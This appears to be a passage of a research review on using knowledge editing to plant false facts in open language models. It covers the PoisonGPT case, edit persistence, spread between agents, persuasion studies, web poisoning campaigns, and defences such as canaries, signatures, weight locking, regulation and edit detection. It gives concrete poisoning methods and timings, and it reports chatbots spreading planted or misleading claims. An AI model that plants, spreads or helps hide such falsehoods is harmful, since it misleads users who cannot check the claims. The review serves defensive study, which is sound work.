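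PoisonGPT therefore shows that a host accepted a model with a planted falsehood, but not how long the model would have stayed online if its makers had kept quiet. Huynh and Hardouin concede that the misspelled name was the weakest part of the scheme. It depended on users mistyping the name, because only EleutherAI's administrators can upload under the real one. An attacker may not need to impersonate anyone, however. *Editing Large Language Models Poses Serious Safety Risks* (Youssef, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes a publisher who offers a model that is better at summarizing news but also contains a few false edits.

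### Building on an edited model

Developers often fine-tune an open model for their own task before they use it, which changes the weights again and could erase a planted fact. In *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2025) tested this in 254 configurations. They edited models with MEMIT, AlphaEdit or MEND, then fine-tuned them on commonsense questions or multi-hop questions unrelated to the edits. The table gives edit success for 100 false facts from CounterFact. To save computing resources, DoRA trains a small set of added weights, while full fine-tuning adjusts all of them.

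| Model and editing method | Before fine-tuning | After DoRA | After full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, MEMIT | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-J, AlphaEdit | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-2 XL, MEMIT | 97% | 82% | 97% |
| GPT-2 XL, AlphaEdit | 100% | 98% | 19% |
| Llama 2, MEMIT | 100% | 97% | 47% |
| Llama 2, AlphaEdit | 100% | 61% | 48% |

An unedited GPT-2 XL scores about 22% on this measure, so a score of 19% means fine-tuning had effectively removed the edits. GPT-J, the model behind PoisonGPT, kept all of its edits. Cheng and colleagues did not test ROME, but MEMIT is its direct successor, so a developer who fine-tuned PoisonGPT would probably have passed the Gagarin claim on to users.

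Cheng and colleagues emphasize how many edits decay. The losses were larger on the stricter zsRE questions, where full fine-tuning reduced edit success by an average of 38% and the two methods that use less compute reduced it by 29% to 30%. *Retention analysis of edited knowledge after fine-tuning* likewise found that the losses depend on the editing method and on the new task. These losses are a serious problem for someone who maintains thousands of useful corrections, but someone who wants to deceive needs only one falsehood to survive. Any one falsehood may be lost, but the table shows that edits often survive.

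### Who would publish the text

No experiment has tested the next step, but Youssef and colleagues argued that it could happen in a position paper at ICML, a machine-learning conference. They say editing software is free, fast and precise, and leaves most of a model's abilities intact. Researchers have already used it to plant misinformation and bias, add hidden triggers and weaken safety training. Sites such as Hugging Face let people upload altered models without verifying how the models were made. Hardly anyone is looking for the problem, and a reader who notices a false statement will probably blame an ordinary AI mistake rather than tampering.

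That last point is persuasive, because unedited models hallucinate too. Their errors give cover to a planted one.

Youssef and colleagues then divide the people involved into four groups and rate the danger to each:

| Group | Vulnerability | Likelihood of attack | Impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creators, who train models from scratch | Low | High | High |
| Fine-tuners, who adapt models to a field | Low | High | Medium |
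| Direct users, who run open models for their own work | Medium | High | Medium |
| Indirect users, who read or use what others produced with a model | High | High | Medium |

Direct users would publish most of the false text. In the paper's example, a journalist polishes articles with an edited model, and the articles reach millions of readers, who are indirect users. Indirect users are the most vulnerable group because they may not know that a model helped write the text, let alone which one.

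The ratings are judgments rather than measurements, and likelihood is "high" for every group, so it doesn't help in deciding which group to protect first. Fine-tuners are rated as having low vulnerability on the assumption that skilled developers choose trustworthy models. If one of them chooses badly, the results for GPT-J suggest that fine-tuning may not correct the mistake. For the journalist example to happen, the article has to touch on the planted fact, the model has to state it in free text, and both the journalist and the editor have to be unable to check it. Youssef and colleagues don't estimate how often all of these would happen together.

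### From one model to another

Some readers of an edited model's text will be other models. *Flooding Spread of Manipulated Knowledge in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Communities* (Ju, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulated chatroom with five agents, which are models acting in assigned roles. The researchers used ROME to plant a falsehood in one agent, for example that the baseball player Kenny Lofton plays football. All five agents could read every message. After three rounds of conversation, the researchers tested whether the four unedited agents gave the planted answer.

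They did this for 1,000 CounterFact falsehoods and three open models. In a second version, they also trained the edited agent to be more persuasive. Finally, they tested unedited agents that had left the chat but could search its stored messages (retrieval-augmented generation). The figures are the percentage of unedited agents' answers that matched the planted ones.

| Model | After the chat, edit only | After the chat, edit and persuasion training | Later, with ten stored excerpts |
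|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 23.1% | 42.3% | 40.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 36.0% | 38.4% | 40.4% |
| Gemma 7B | 47.3% | 50.9% | 50.7% |

The same models gave the planted answer at most 1.5% of the time when they had no chat to read. Spread increased with the number of rounds and was weaker in larger groups. With the persuasive Vicuna agent, the rate fell from 45.8% with one unedited partner to 28.8% with nine. Offensive falsehoods spread less, reaching between 15% and 18% of answers in the CounterFact version of the test.

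The unedited agents also influenced the edited one. The edited Vicuna agent gave the planted answer 98.6% of the time on its own, but only 54.4% of the time after a chat with four unedited agents, or 62.7% if it had the persuasion training. Gemma showed a similar drop, but Llama 3 did not. This fits Ma and colleagues' finding that edited models often abandon a planted fact in conversation.

The unedited agents did not learn anything lasting from the chat. The false claim was only in their context, much as in in-context editing, and Ju and colleagues note that its influence ends when an agent leaves the chat. Storing conversations for later retrieval extends that influence. In that test, only one of the 1,000 conversations in the database concerned the fact in question, but the search still retrieved enough of it to mislead the agents. With ten excerpts to read, Vicuna gave the planted answer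 in 40.5% of cases and the true one in 28.5%.

These were small models from 2023 and 2024 that had no tools for checking a claim. A newer simulation, *When Truth Is Distributed* (2026), suggests that the problem persists. Each agent held different evidence, which the group had to combine, and one deceptive agent with a key piece did great damage. Honest agents sometimes kept relaying the false evidence after the deceiver had left. Adding observers with no evidence of their own weakened agreement on the false answer, but the group became uncertain instead of finding the true one.

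Public communities of agents already exist. *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (2026) names one, Moltbook, as part of the reason for studying how fabricated claims spread between agents, though its experiments used simulated networks.

### Back into training data

A stored chat misleads a model only when the model retrieves it. But if text from an edited model entered a later model's training data, the falsehood could become part of the later model's weights, and that model could repeat it without retrieving the original text. The experiments with synthetic documents support part of this idea, since models did absorb false claims from machine-written text.

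But those experiments used thousands of documents per claim in concentrated form. A few articles written with an edited model would be a tiny part of a web-sized training set, and on a subject like the moon landing, true accounts would vastly outnumber them. A model seems more likely to learn a false claim about an obscure subject with few other descriptions online, but the experiments did not test either case under realistic conditions.

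People can also try to corrupt future models without using an edited model. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* describes an online movement that tries to feed misleading material to future systems to make them less useful.

### Whether readers would believe it

The best evidence on how false text affects belief comes from models that researchers told to mislead people, not from edited models. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, rated their belief in it from 0 to 100, talked to a chatbot that argued for or against it, and then rated their belief again.

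A version of GPT-4o stripped of its safeguards raised belief in the theory by 13.6 points when it argued for it and lowered belief by 12.1 points when it argued against it. The standard GPT-4o had similar effects in both directions. On average, false claims changed belief about as much as true ones, although very large changes of mind were more common when the chatbot argued against the theory. Three newer models, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4, raised belief by 16 to 23 points. GPT-5.2 mostly refused to promote the theories or argued against them, and belief fell by 14.0 points.

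Corrections worked well. After a misleading conversation with the first model, participants learned that the chatbot might have deceived them, and a second chatbot rebutted its false claims. Belief fell by 19.2 points and ended 5.8 points below where it had started. But the correction came immediately, from a chatbot that had the full transcript. Someone who reads a planted falsehood in an article is unlikely to get a correction like this.

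Costello and colleagues also told the standard GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments. When it argued for a theory under this instruction, 5.9% of its supporting claims were clearly false, down from 22.8%, and belief rose by 4.6 points instead of 11.9. Part of the remaining effect came from true statements that the model selected or arranged misleadingly. The instruction made arguments against the theories only slightly less persuasive.

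The accuracy instruction works because the model can largely tell which claims are false, but a false edit may remove that ability for the planted fact. The instruction might do little for models trained on synthetic documents, which mostly kept their false claims despite warnings. It might help more after a ROME edit, which is easier to dislodge. GPT-5.2's resistance has the same weakness because it also depends on recognizing the falsehood.

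Believing a claim did not make people much more willing to repeat it. In the fourth experiment, participants also wrote mock social media posts. After Claude or Grok argued for a theory, the share who would publicly post in its favor rose by just under nine percentage points, which was not statistically significant. After a chatbot argued against it, that share fell by 23.9 points across the four models. If people behave similarly outside the experiment, many who accept a planted falsehood will not repeat it.

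A more basic difference from these chatbots is that an edited model has no instruction to persuade. It gives a wrong answer when the subject comes up. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports an experiment closer to that situation. 3,160 people received a chatbot for everyday use, and for some of them it quietly argued against their view on universal basic income whenever a conversation offered a natural opening.

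Eight weeks with the covert chatbot moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for a single openly persuasive conversation. The chatbot had few chances to bring up basic income, and after five weeks only a third of its users had seen it do so. The researchers then added economic news and suggested topics to the platform, but 40% of users had still not seen a mention by the end.

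A planted fact faces the same limit, since the Gagarin claim reaches only users whose questions involve the moon landing. The comparison is less reassuring about whether those users would believe it, because Velez and colleagues tried to change opinions that people already held, while someone asking a factual question may have no reason to resist the answer.

### Public cases with a different cause

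News reports on several false AI answers in 2026 describe people changing what a model reads, not its weights. Spider's Web's *Chatbot uznał, że Donald Trump nie żyje* (2026) reports that in June an internet joke led a chatbot to announce that Donald Trump had died. AdNews' *Poison groups are 'lobotomising' AI systems* (2026) identifies the system as DuckDuckGo's search summary and gives rabies as the supposed cause of death. The article connects the episode to groups that plant misinformation for AI systems to pick up. One of them, a Reddit forum created in January, had 46,000 followers by August.

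*AI Chatbots Won't Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports a test by the company Podqi in which risky shopping sites appeared in 15% of Perplexity's answers, 8% of ChatGPT's and 4% of Gemini's. More than half of those answers recommended the site. The article also mentions a BBC journalist who got ChatGPT to tell other users that he was a champion hot-dog eater. In September, *Израильские специалисты выявили кампанию внедрения фальшивых контактных данных в ИИ-платформы* (NEWSru.co.il, 2026) reported that Israeli specialists had found a campaign to plant fake contact details in AI platforms.

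Anyone who can post online can plant false text on the web, and that text can affect popular chatbots without anyone downloading anything. Planted text is also easier to trace and repair than an edited model, since an investigator can find the page and a company can block it. An edited model can repeat its falsehood offline, with no source to inspect. PoisonGPT became known because its makers announced it, so known cases are a poor guide to how many edited models people use.

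### Three objections

Youssef and colleagues consider three reasons their warning might be exaggerated. One is that editing ruins models. They reply that researchers have repaired the worst failures, and that most side effects come from locate-and-edit methods while other methods seem free of them. The claim about repairs holds up, and an attacker who needs only a few edits would rarely cause the collapse that follows thousands of edits. But the claim about other methods is wrong, because MEND, which uses a trained network to make edits, caused some of the largest unintended changes in Halevy and colleagues' tests of facts about people. Such errors could expose an edit to an attentive user, but they would not make the model unusable.

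Another objection is that most people use proprietary systems such as ChatGPT, whose weights outsiders can't alter. Youssef and colleagues answer that journalists and organizations with private data often prefer open models, and that an employee could tamper with a proprietary one. So some people are exposed, but the paper gives no usage figures, and the widespread use of proprietary systems probably still limits the danger.

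The paper should give more weight to its point about employees, because a change made inside a company reaches users without anyone downloading a model. In May 2025 the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. Velez and colleagues cite this to illustrate how companies could steer users through prompts or training, but they do not attribute it to edited weights. People noticed the claims because they were so out of place, and a false fact that appeared only when relevant would be harder to spot.

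The remaining objection is that the risk is not new, since unedited models already produce bias and misinformation. Youssef and colleagues reply that edits can be more targeted and more severe, and that detection tools that look for systematic patterns may miss them. Edits can indeed be more targeted, which fits the finding that a few false edits barely change scores on general benchmarks. But the claim that they can be more severe lacks support. Costello and colleagues substantially changed people's beliefs using only a prompt, and a false web page can mislead a chatbot that millions use.

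A misleading prompt works only while someone controls the prompt, and a false web page works only while the model keeps finding it. Editing a model puts the falsehood in the model file, so a developer can download the model in good faith, write a prompt with no false information, run the model without internet access and still publish the false claim.

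## Practices for handling false facts and edited models

Most researchers who plant false facts in language models don't intend to mislead anyone, but their test data, code and edited models can still reach people who do, or people who don't know about the false facts. Researchers can reduce that risk through the facts they choose, the way they store edits and what they publish. Model hosts and developers can add their own checks. Hardly anyone has tested these practices as safeguards, and the best-tested one was designed for a different problem.

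### From warnings to named safeguards

In 2021 De Cao and colleagues argued that editing does not worsen the harms language models already cause and could reduce them, since developers could correct a model once they found a problem. They then noted in two sentences that a malicious user could insert incorrect knowledge, but they proposed no safeguard.

The ROME and MEMIT papers of 2022 give a similar warning and also advise readers not to treat a language model as an authoritative source of facts. This advice does not cover what people who edit models should do.

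Statements from 2026 place more requirements on people who edit models. Zhang and colleagues, whose REVIVE filter keeps a model working through thousands of edits, restrict their method to controlled research. They oppose deploying it "without appropriate safeguards and oversight" but don't specify the safeguards.

In *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Park and Jo (2026) name two practices, human oversight and provenance tracking. Provenance tracking means keeping a record of where a model came from and how people have changed it. They studied masked diffusion models, a newer kind of language model that starts with a row of blanks and fills them in over several steps. The editing method MEMIT worked on these models when the new answer was one token long but often failed on longer answers. In LLaDA, one of these models, edit success fell from 92% for one-token answers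 to 27% for four-token answers. Park and Jo's correction raised the four-token rate to 73%.

They see no risks in their analysis beyond those of knowledge editing in general, but they call for particular care as editing extends to new kinds of model. This may understate the risks. About 98% of the false answers in CounterFact are a single token for LLaDA, while many claims someone might want to spread are longer.

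Guo, Mao and Guo (2026) warn in *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* that editing can make false claims "accessible through multiple phrasings and query directions". Their own results illustrate this risk. With their method, LLaDA's score on reversed questions rose from 22.4% before editing to 63.2% afterwards. They also report how much else the edits changed, and add that these results "do not establish safety for deployment".

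The wording has become more specific since 2021, but these statements still don't specify who would keep the provenance record or what a human overseer should look for. Monitoring is also a problem because, as Youssef and colleagues point out, current ways of detecting edits require continuous analysis of a model's output and internal states, which few people who download a model are likely to do.

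### Choosing facts that do less harm

Many false edits involve real people. Earlier examples changed Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue and made Richard Dawkins the author of a Stephen King novel. *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (Gao, Kujanpää and colleagues, 2026) introduced FictBio, a test set that replaces some of these people with invented ones. Its edits are based on real updates in MQuAKE, such as a new government official or company head, but name a fictional person with a short machine-written biography instead. In one example, the new chief executive of McDonald's is Robert Sterling.

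Gao and colleagues did this to get cleaner measurements, not to prevent misinformation. A model may already have learned something about a real person, which makes it harder to tell what the edit added. Random swaps between real things can also produce very odd edits, such as making Swedish the official language of Japan.

FictBio avoids giving a real person a job they don't have, but McDonald's is a real company with a different chief executive, so a model edited this way would misinform anyone who used it. Inventing the subject as well, as Dang and colleagues did in their study of fine-tuning, would remove that problem. However, the test would no longer measure whether an edit overwrites a stored fact, because the model has none about an invented subject. Dang and colleagues' results also showed that inventing the subject does not prevent unintended errors.

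Results on fictional people may also not carry over to false facts. Gao and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B on questions that required the new facts, using answers the same model had given when its prompt included a background story. After training on final answers alone, the model got 94.4% of FictBio's multi-hop questions about fictional people right when it reasoned step by step. With the same training on false facts from MQuAKE, it got 89.0% right when it answered directly, but 43.6% when it reasoned first.

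In one case, the model recalled a planted marriage between Harry Kendall Thaw and Vishal Bhardwaj, called it fictional and went back to what it had known before. Reasoning can therefore lead a model to reject a planted fact, and a study that used only FictBio would have missed this.

An editing method can be harmful even if the data used to test it is harmless. When Gao and colleagues included written-out reasoning in the training, the model reached the answer implied by MQuAKE's false facts 83.0% of the time while reasoning step by step, compared with 14.2% for AlphaEdit.

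Editing with real updates avoids false content, at least until the facts change again. Orange's *A dataset designed as a resource to perform atomic factual knowledge updates* presents WikiFactDiff, which records how facts changed between two dates and includes neighboring facts to check for side effects. Researchers can build their own version with different dates, which is useful because a model trained after the later date may already know the update. However, scores from studies that use different dates are not directly comparable. Real updates have also spread further than false facts in several tests, so they may make a method look better at overwriting firmly stored knowledge than it is.

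Researchers could instead keep using false facts but leave out the most dangerous ones, such as claims about medicines, elections or living people. Gao and colleagues filtered MQuAKE only to remove logically invalid edits and questions that the unedited model could not answer, so harmful claims could easily remain.

Filtering out harmful false facts would limit the damage if the data or an edited model leaked. Filtering every dataset would also rule out studies that measure such damage, like Han and colleagues' work on false medical facts. There doesn't seem to be a published test of how much this filtering would change editing scores, although one would be fairly easy to run.

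### Labels and exclusion markers

Anyone can download CounterFact. On the project page for ROME, Meng and colleagues describe it as containing thousands of counterfactuals. Bau Lab (2022), the research group that hosts the 43-megabyte file, describes it in its download directory only as "The CounterFact data set". Someone who found the file there would have to guess from the name that it contains false facts, or open it and see that each record has a true and a false answer.

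Other people have since published their own versions of CounterFact. Hugging Face's *counterfact-tracing* keeps the true and false answers in separate, clearly named columns. Hugging Face's *counterfact-simple* turns the data into single statements and labels each one true or false. It has 131,514 statements, six for each of CounterFact's 21,919 records. That would fit three wordings per record, each with one true and one false ending, in which case 65,757 of the statements would be false. The dataset's description consists of one sentence and the placeholder "More Information needed".

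These labels help people who look at the table and programs that read the label column, but not programs that collect only the statements. Even a label that stays with the text may do little, since the warnings Slocum and colleagues tried hardly protected models from plausible false claims, and many of CounterFact's claims are fairly plausible.

Keeping the data out of training altogether would be more reliable. Some test creators add a canary, a unique string that developers can search for in order to exclude the file. Adding one takes almost no effort, but it works only if developers run the search and every copy keeps the string. A reformatted version like *counterfact-simple* could accidentally lose it. OpenAI found parts of BIG-bench, a large collection of tests for language models, in GPT-4's training data even though BIG-bench carries a canary, according to the *GPT-4 Technical Report*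 (2023).

An unmarked copy of CounterFact would probably not teach a later model many falsehoods. Slocum and colleagues used tens of thousands of documents for each claim, whereas *counterfact-simple* appears to state each falsehood three times. The copy seems more likely to damage the test itself, because a model trained on the records might recognize them when researchers later use them for editing.

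### Keeping edits separate from the model

During an experiment, the simplest precaution is to undo each edit before making the next one. The evaluation program released with ROME copies the matrix it will change, makes the edit, runs the tests and then restores the original matrix. EasyEdit, an editing toolkit, also restores the weights between edits unless the user requests sequential editing.

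For GPT-J, this means storing one matrix of about 67 million numbers, roughly 1% of the model. The program writes back the original numbers, so the recovery is exact. No false fact remains afterward unless someone saved a copy of the edited model.

This precaution doesn't suit research on how edits accumulate. Zhang and colleagues had to leave thousands of edits in place, and after 10,000 edits the models with REVIVE kept an average of 86.34% of their original GLUE performance. A model that holds so many edits and still performs this well would be among the worst to lose track of.

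An adapter can also keep an edit separate from the model. Gao and colleagues trained their edits into a LoRA adapter, a small set of added weights that works alongside the original ones. This could serve as a safeguard, though they don't present it as one. Removing the adapter restores the original model, and someone who receives only the original file can't pick up the false facts by accident.

A ROME edit could be stored in a similar way. Its formula adds Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ to the weight matrix, so the two vectors Λ and C⁻¹k* contain the whole change. For GPT-J, they have 4,096 and 16,384 entries, so the edit can be stored as 20,480 numbers instead of 67 million. Loading the edited model then takes some extra work. The protection ends once someone merges the change into the main weights and shares the result, and common software can do the merge with one command.

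Researchers can also report locality, which measures how well an edit preserves unrelated behavior, so that later users know how much else changed. On CounterFact, Guo and colleagues' method scored 89.9% for locality in LLaDA, compared with 68.3% for a simpler version. In another model, Dream, it scored 88.3%, slightly below the simpler version's 89.9%.

Scores on neighboring subjects are easy to misread. Park and Jo let the model write its own answer, so their score also depends on whether the model knew the neighboring facts before editing. They advise comparing it with the unedited model's score. Zhang and colleagues found that an editing method called NSE scored 86.1% on neighboring subjects in Llama-3-8B but only 44.4% on rewordings of the edited facts. Adding REVIVE raised the score on rewordings to 92.3% but lowered the score on neighboring subjects to 65.7%. The researchers suspect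 that NSE scored well on neighboring subjects partly because some of its edits had failed.

A high locality score, even an accurate one, is only partly desirable when the edit is false, because the model gives fewer strange answers that might make readers suspicious.

### Releasing an edited model

After the experiment, researchers have to decide whether to share the edited model and on what terms.

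| Practice | What it can prevent | What it costs | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withholding the edited weights | People using the model by mistake | Others have to repeat the edits to check the results | No direct test |
| Research-only license | Commercial use by people who respect the license | Companies can't use the model in their own products, even for good purposes | No direct test |
| Access on request | Anonymous downloads | Delays for users and work for the publisher | A leak from another restricted model |
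| A description that lists every edit | Users mistaking a planted fact for ordinary knowledge | The edits can't stay secret | PoisonGPT's incomplete disclaimer |

Withholding an edited model's weights guards against accidents but does little to stop a determined person. Youssef and colleagues cite timings for editing ten facts in a 7-billion-parameter Llama model. MEND took less than 7 seconds, after its editor network was trained, and MEMIT took almost 170 seconds. Because the code and the false facts are public, people can quickly recreate many edited models. Withholding weights makes more difference for models trained on synthetic documents, which take more money and computing power to reproduce.

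Sakamoto, Ablin and colleagues (2026), in *Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation*, note that open-model licenses give legal protection but no technical enforcement. A research-use clause is unlikely to deter someone who plans to spread misinformation.

Giving access only on request may not keep a model's weights private. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its first Llama model only to people it had approved, and within about a week they were circulating publicly. Keeping a list of recipients is still useful, because the publisher can contact them if a problem turns up later.

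A good description of an edited model would give each false claim, the true answer, the editing method and the weights that changed. PoisonGPT's disclaimer left out the planted claim, so users had reason to be careful but didn't know which claim was false. Full disclosure won't suit every experiment. The traps Wang and colleagues propose for misaligned models depend on the model being unable to identify which of its facts are false, and a public list could end up in its training data or search results.

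### What model hosts could check

Youssef and colleagues suggest having the host or a third party verify that an uploaded model results solely from the training its publisher describes, but they don't explain how. The most direct way would be to repeat the training, which requires the same data and about as much computing power as the first time. Two runs on different hardware seldom produce identical weights, so the host would have to accept small differences, and a single edit might be small enough to go unnoticed among them.

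A model could also pass this check and still contain the falsehood if its publisher trained it on false documents and described the procedure honestly, or started from a model that someone else had already edited. In Cheng and colleagues' tests, GPT-J kept all of its MEMIT edits through fine-tuning, so the host would also have to verify every earlier version, back to the original developer's. Verification would still make it harder to pass off an edited model as an ordinary improvement, and Youssef and colleagues add that it would help other researchers reproduce results.

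Their "Edit Declaration Badge" would take much less work. Publishers could choose to list their editing methods and the facts they changed, and the host would reward thorough disclosure with a badge and a prominent place in its collections. Youssef and colleagues keep disclosure voluntary because mandatory checks would be hard to run for every model.

The badge suits honest researchers, who have little reason to hide a test edit. But an attacker could declare several harmless edits, leave out a false one, and receive a badge that makes the model look more trustworthy than other models. Unless someone has checked the declarations, hosts would do better to display them without promoting the models. Youssef and colleagues offer both proposals as ideas for future work and do not test them.

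### Why a signature proves origin and not truth

A digital signature lets a user check who published a model file and whether the file has changed since. The publisher's software computes a hash, a short fingerprint of the file, and signs it with a secret key. The user's software computes the hash of the downloaded copy and checks it against the signature with the matching public key. Changing a single weight changes the hash, so the check fails. In 2025, the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released version 1.0 of a tool for signing models.

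Signatures would have helped against PoisonGPT. If EleutherAI had signed GPT-J, users could have checked for its signature and found it missing from Mithril Security's edited copy. But Mithril could have signed the edited model with its own key, and a check against that key would have passed because the file was the one Mithril had published. A signature check uses only the bits of the weights, so it can't detect that a model has been edited to give a false answer about who walked on the moon.

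A signature also can't reveal changes made before signing. If an employee adds a false fact to a model and the company then signs it, the signature is still valid. Even legitimate changes, such as fine-tuning or compression, produce a new file that needs a new signature. The provenance record that Park and Jo recommend could link these signatures into a chain, but one careless or dishonest signer would be enough to let a false edit through.

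Signatures on model files don't cover prompts. Youssef and colleagues describe an attacker who alters a user's prompts on the way to a remote model. This in-context editing leaves the weights unchanged, so the signature remains valid.

### Weights that resist unauthorized change

Youssef and colleagues also propose models that only the holder of a private key could edit without ruining the models' general abilities. They concede that such models may be hard to build.

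Sakamoto and colleagues, who worked on the related problem of making fine-tuning difficult, explain why such defenses tend to fail. Anyone who downloads an open model can see every weight, and the defense has to hold even if that person knows how it works. Consider a small network W₂ReLU(W₁x), where x is the input and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. A developer can divide the first matrix by a large number a and multiply the second by the same number:

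(aW₂) ReLU(a⁻¹W₁x) = W₂ ReLU(W₁x)

The output stays the same, but training becomes harder because small changes to the first matrix now have large effects. To undo this, an attacker only has to notice that one matrix is unusually small and the other unusually large, then scale them back.

A developer could look for a less obvious defense by training the model to resist further training, but this means using optimization to find weights that defeat optimization. Sakamoto and colleagues tried a simplified version of this on a small network that recognizes handwritten digits, using 29 penalty strengths and three learning rates. No run greatly increased either of their two rough measures of training difficulty while keeping the network's original behavior. The scaling trick makes training harder and preserves behavior, so such weights exist, but these runs did not find them.

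Their own method, DLR-Lock, makes training expensive instead of trying to make it impossible. A computer that runs a model can discard intermediate results as it goes, but a computer that trains one has to keep them or compute them again. DLR-Lock replaces each feed-forward layer with a long chain of thin layers that imitates the original and has about the same number of weights in total. Each thin layer computes

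hᵢ₊₁ = hᵢ + αᵢUᵢσ(Vᵢ norm(hᵢ))

where hᵢ is the model's internal state after i thin layers, a list of d numbers. After a rescaling step (norm), Vᵢ reduces the list to r numbers, σ is a simple nonlinear function, Uᵢ expands the result back to d numbers, and αᵢ is a learned scale. A thin layer has about 2dr weights, so halving r doubles the number of layers that fit into the same total. For a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters and r = 32, the chain has 140 to 150 thin layers, and training has to deal with the intermediate results of all of them.

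The lock also affects ordinary users, who get a slower and sometimes less accurate model. The locked model's score on MMLU fell from 40.3% to 36.8%, and its score on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, fell from 55.9% to 50.7%. Its BoolQ score stayed at 63.8%. In a model with 8 billion parameters, the strongest version of the lock made prompt processing 2.35 times slower for texts of 1,024 tokens and 1.22 times slower for texts of 32,768 tokens. A weaker version with 35 thin layers slowed processing of the longer texts by only 4%.

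Sakamoto and colleagues estimate that fine-tuning the locked model to its best result on a set of Wikipedia text took at least 6.4 times as much computation as reaching the same result with the unlocked model. The locked model never matched the unlocked model's best result. In their unoptimized software, the locked model took 109 times as much processor time, which they say overstates the difference for a well-equipped attacker. Converting the thin layers back into ordinary ones takes about as much computation as the locking did, but one person could do it and share the result.

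The attacks they describe aim to adapt the model to a new task, which is a much bigger job than planting a false fact. MEMIT's 170 seconds for ten facts would become about 18 minutes if the work took 6.4 times as long, and about five hours if it took 109 times as long. These estimates are rough because someone would first have to adapt MEMIT to the thin layers.

It might also work less well there. In the small Qwen3 model, the keys inside a thin layer would have only 32 numbers instead of thousands, so the keys of different subjects would probably overlap more. An edit to a fact about the Eiffel Tower could disturb more of its neighbors, as in the earlier toy example. But the lock leaves the attention layers unchanged, so an attacker could try to edit those or choose another open model.

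Sakamoto and colleagues acknowledge that the lock also makes harmless fine-tuning more expensive. That would include training to correct a model's mistakes.

### What the EU AI Act requires

Few laws deal with changes to a finished model. Youssef and colleagues found that most rules, including China's 2023 measures on generative AI and the California AI Transparency Act, focus on training and training data if they address risks at all. They name Article 15(5) of the EU's AI Act as an exception, which they say addresses the risk of malicious changes to language models and requires preventive measures.

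The article is narrower than that. It requires high-risk AI systems to be resilient against "attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance" by exploiting weaknesses in the system. Where appropriate, providers must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to several kinds of attack, including model poisoning, which the Act describes as manipulating pre-trained components used in training. The article never mentions language models or knowledge editing, but a false edit to an open model that a company then builds on would fit that description fairly well.

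The restriction to high-risk systems excludes many cases in which false text could reach the public. The Act's high-risk list includes systems that assess people's creditworthiness and systems that evaluate students' learning. The article would therefore apply to another example from Youssef and colleagues, a bank whose loan model approves any application containing an attacker's secret trigger words. It would probably not apply to a journalist who polishes articles with an edited model, or to the school history chatbot that Huynh and Hardouin imagined, unless the chatbot also graded students. A developer who plants a falsehood in its own model may also fall outside the article, since the developer is not an unauthorized third party.

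The requirement has also not taken effect yet. An amendment in force since July 27, 2026 delayed it from August 2026 to December 2, 2027 for most high-risk systems, and from August 2027 to August 2, 2028 for those built into regulated products, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026). Until December 2027, even a bank that builds its own loan system on a downloaded model has no duty under Article 15(5) to protect it against malicious edits.

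## Finding and undoing false edits

People who download an open model can't count on its publisher to declare every false edit, so researchers have looked for ways to find edits in the model itself and undo them. How much a checker can find and undo depends on what they have to start with.

| Task | What the checker has | What the checker can learn or do |
|---|---|---|
| Test a suspected fact | The edited model and a claim to ask it about | Whether that answer comes from an edit |
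| Tell whether anyone edited the weights | The weights and some ordinary text | Whether there was an edit, but not what it changed |
| Recover the planted answer | The edited weights and a tool trained on other edits | The new object, such as "Rome" |
| Restore the old answer | The edited weights | The model's earlier answer, whether or not it was true |

A checker who also has the original model may need none of these methods. Comparing the two files shows which weights differ, and copying the original weights back removes the edit exactly. A school that had downloaded PoisonGPT could have replaced it with EleutherAI's GPT-J. Finding and undoing an edit is harder when the original is unavailable, or when later training has changed so many weights that a comparison no longer isolates the edit.

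### Testing a suspected fact

*Has this Fact been Edited?* (2024), by Youssef, Zhao and colleagues, introduced the task of deciding whether a model's answer comes from its original training or from a later edit. The researchers planted facts in GPT-J and GPT2-XL with four editing methods and kept only the edits that also worked on a reworded question. For each fact, they recorded the model's internal state just before it answered and the 1,000 highest probabilities it gave to next tokens. They then trained a simple classifier to distinguish edited from unedited facts, using 63 examples of each.

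The probabilities help identify edited facts because editing often makes the model assign unusually high probabilities to the edited answers. ROME and MEND raise these probabilities most, while MALMEN raises them only slightly. MEND also raises the probabilities of unedited answers, which makes them harder to distinguish from the edited ones.

The table gives F1 scores, which combine precision (the share of flagged facts that were edits) and recall (the share of edits that the classifier flagged). On models without edits, the classifier scored between 46% and 50%, about what guessing would give.

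| Editing method | GPT-J, zsRE | GPT-J, CounterFact | GPT2-XL, zsRE | GPT2-XL, CounterFact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 98.0% | 90.7% | 96.6% | 92.7% |
| MEMIT | 88.7% | 77.9% | 74.2% | 74.5% |
| MEND | 81.4% | 59.4% | 72.5% | 53.6% |
| MALMEN | 76.0% | 62.0% | 70.4% | 67.7% |

The lowest score is partly the classifier's fault, since it rose from 53.6% to 73.0% when the researchers used only the probabilities.

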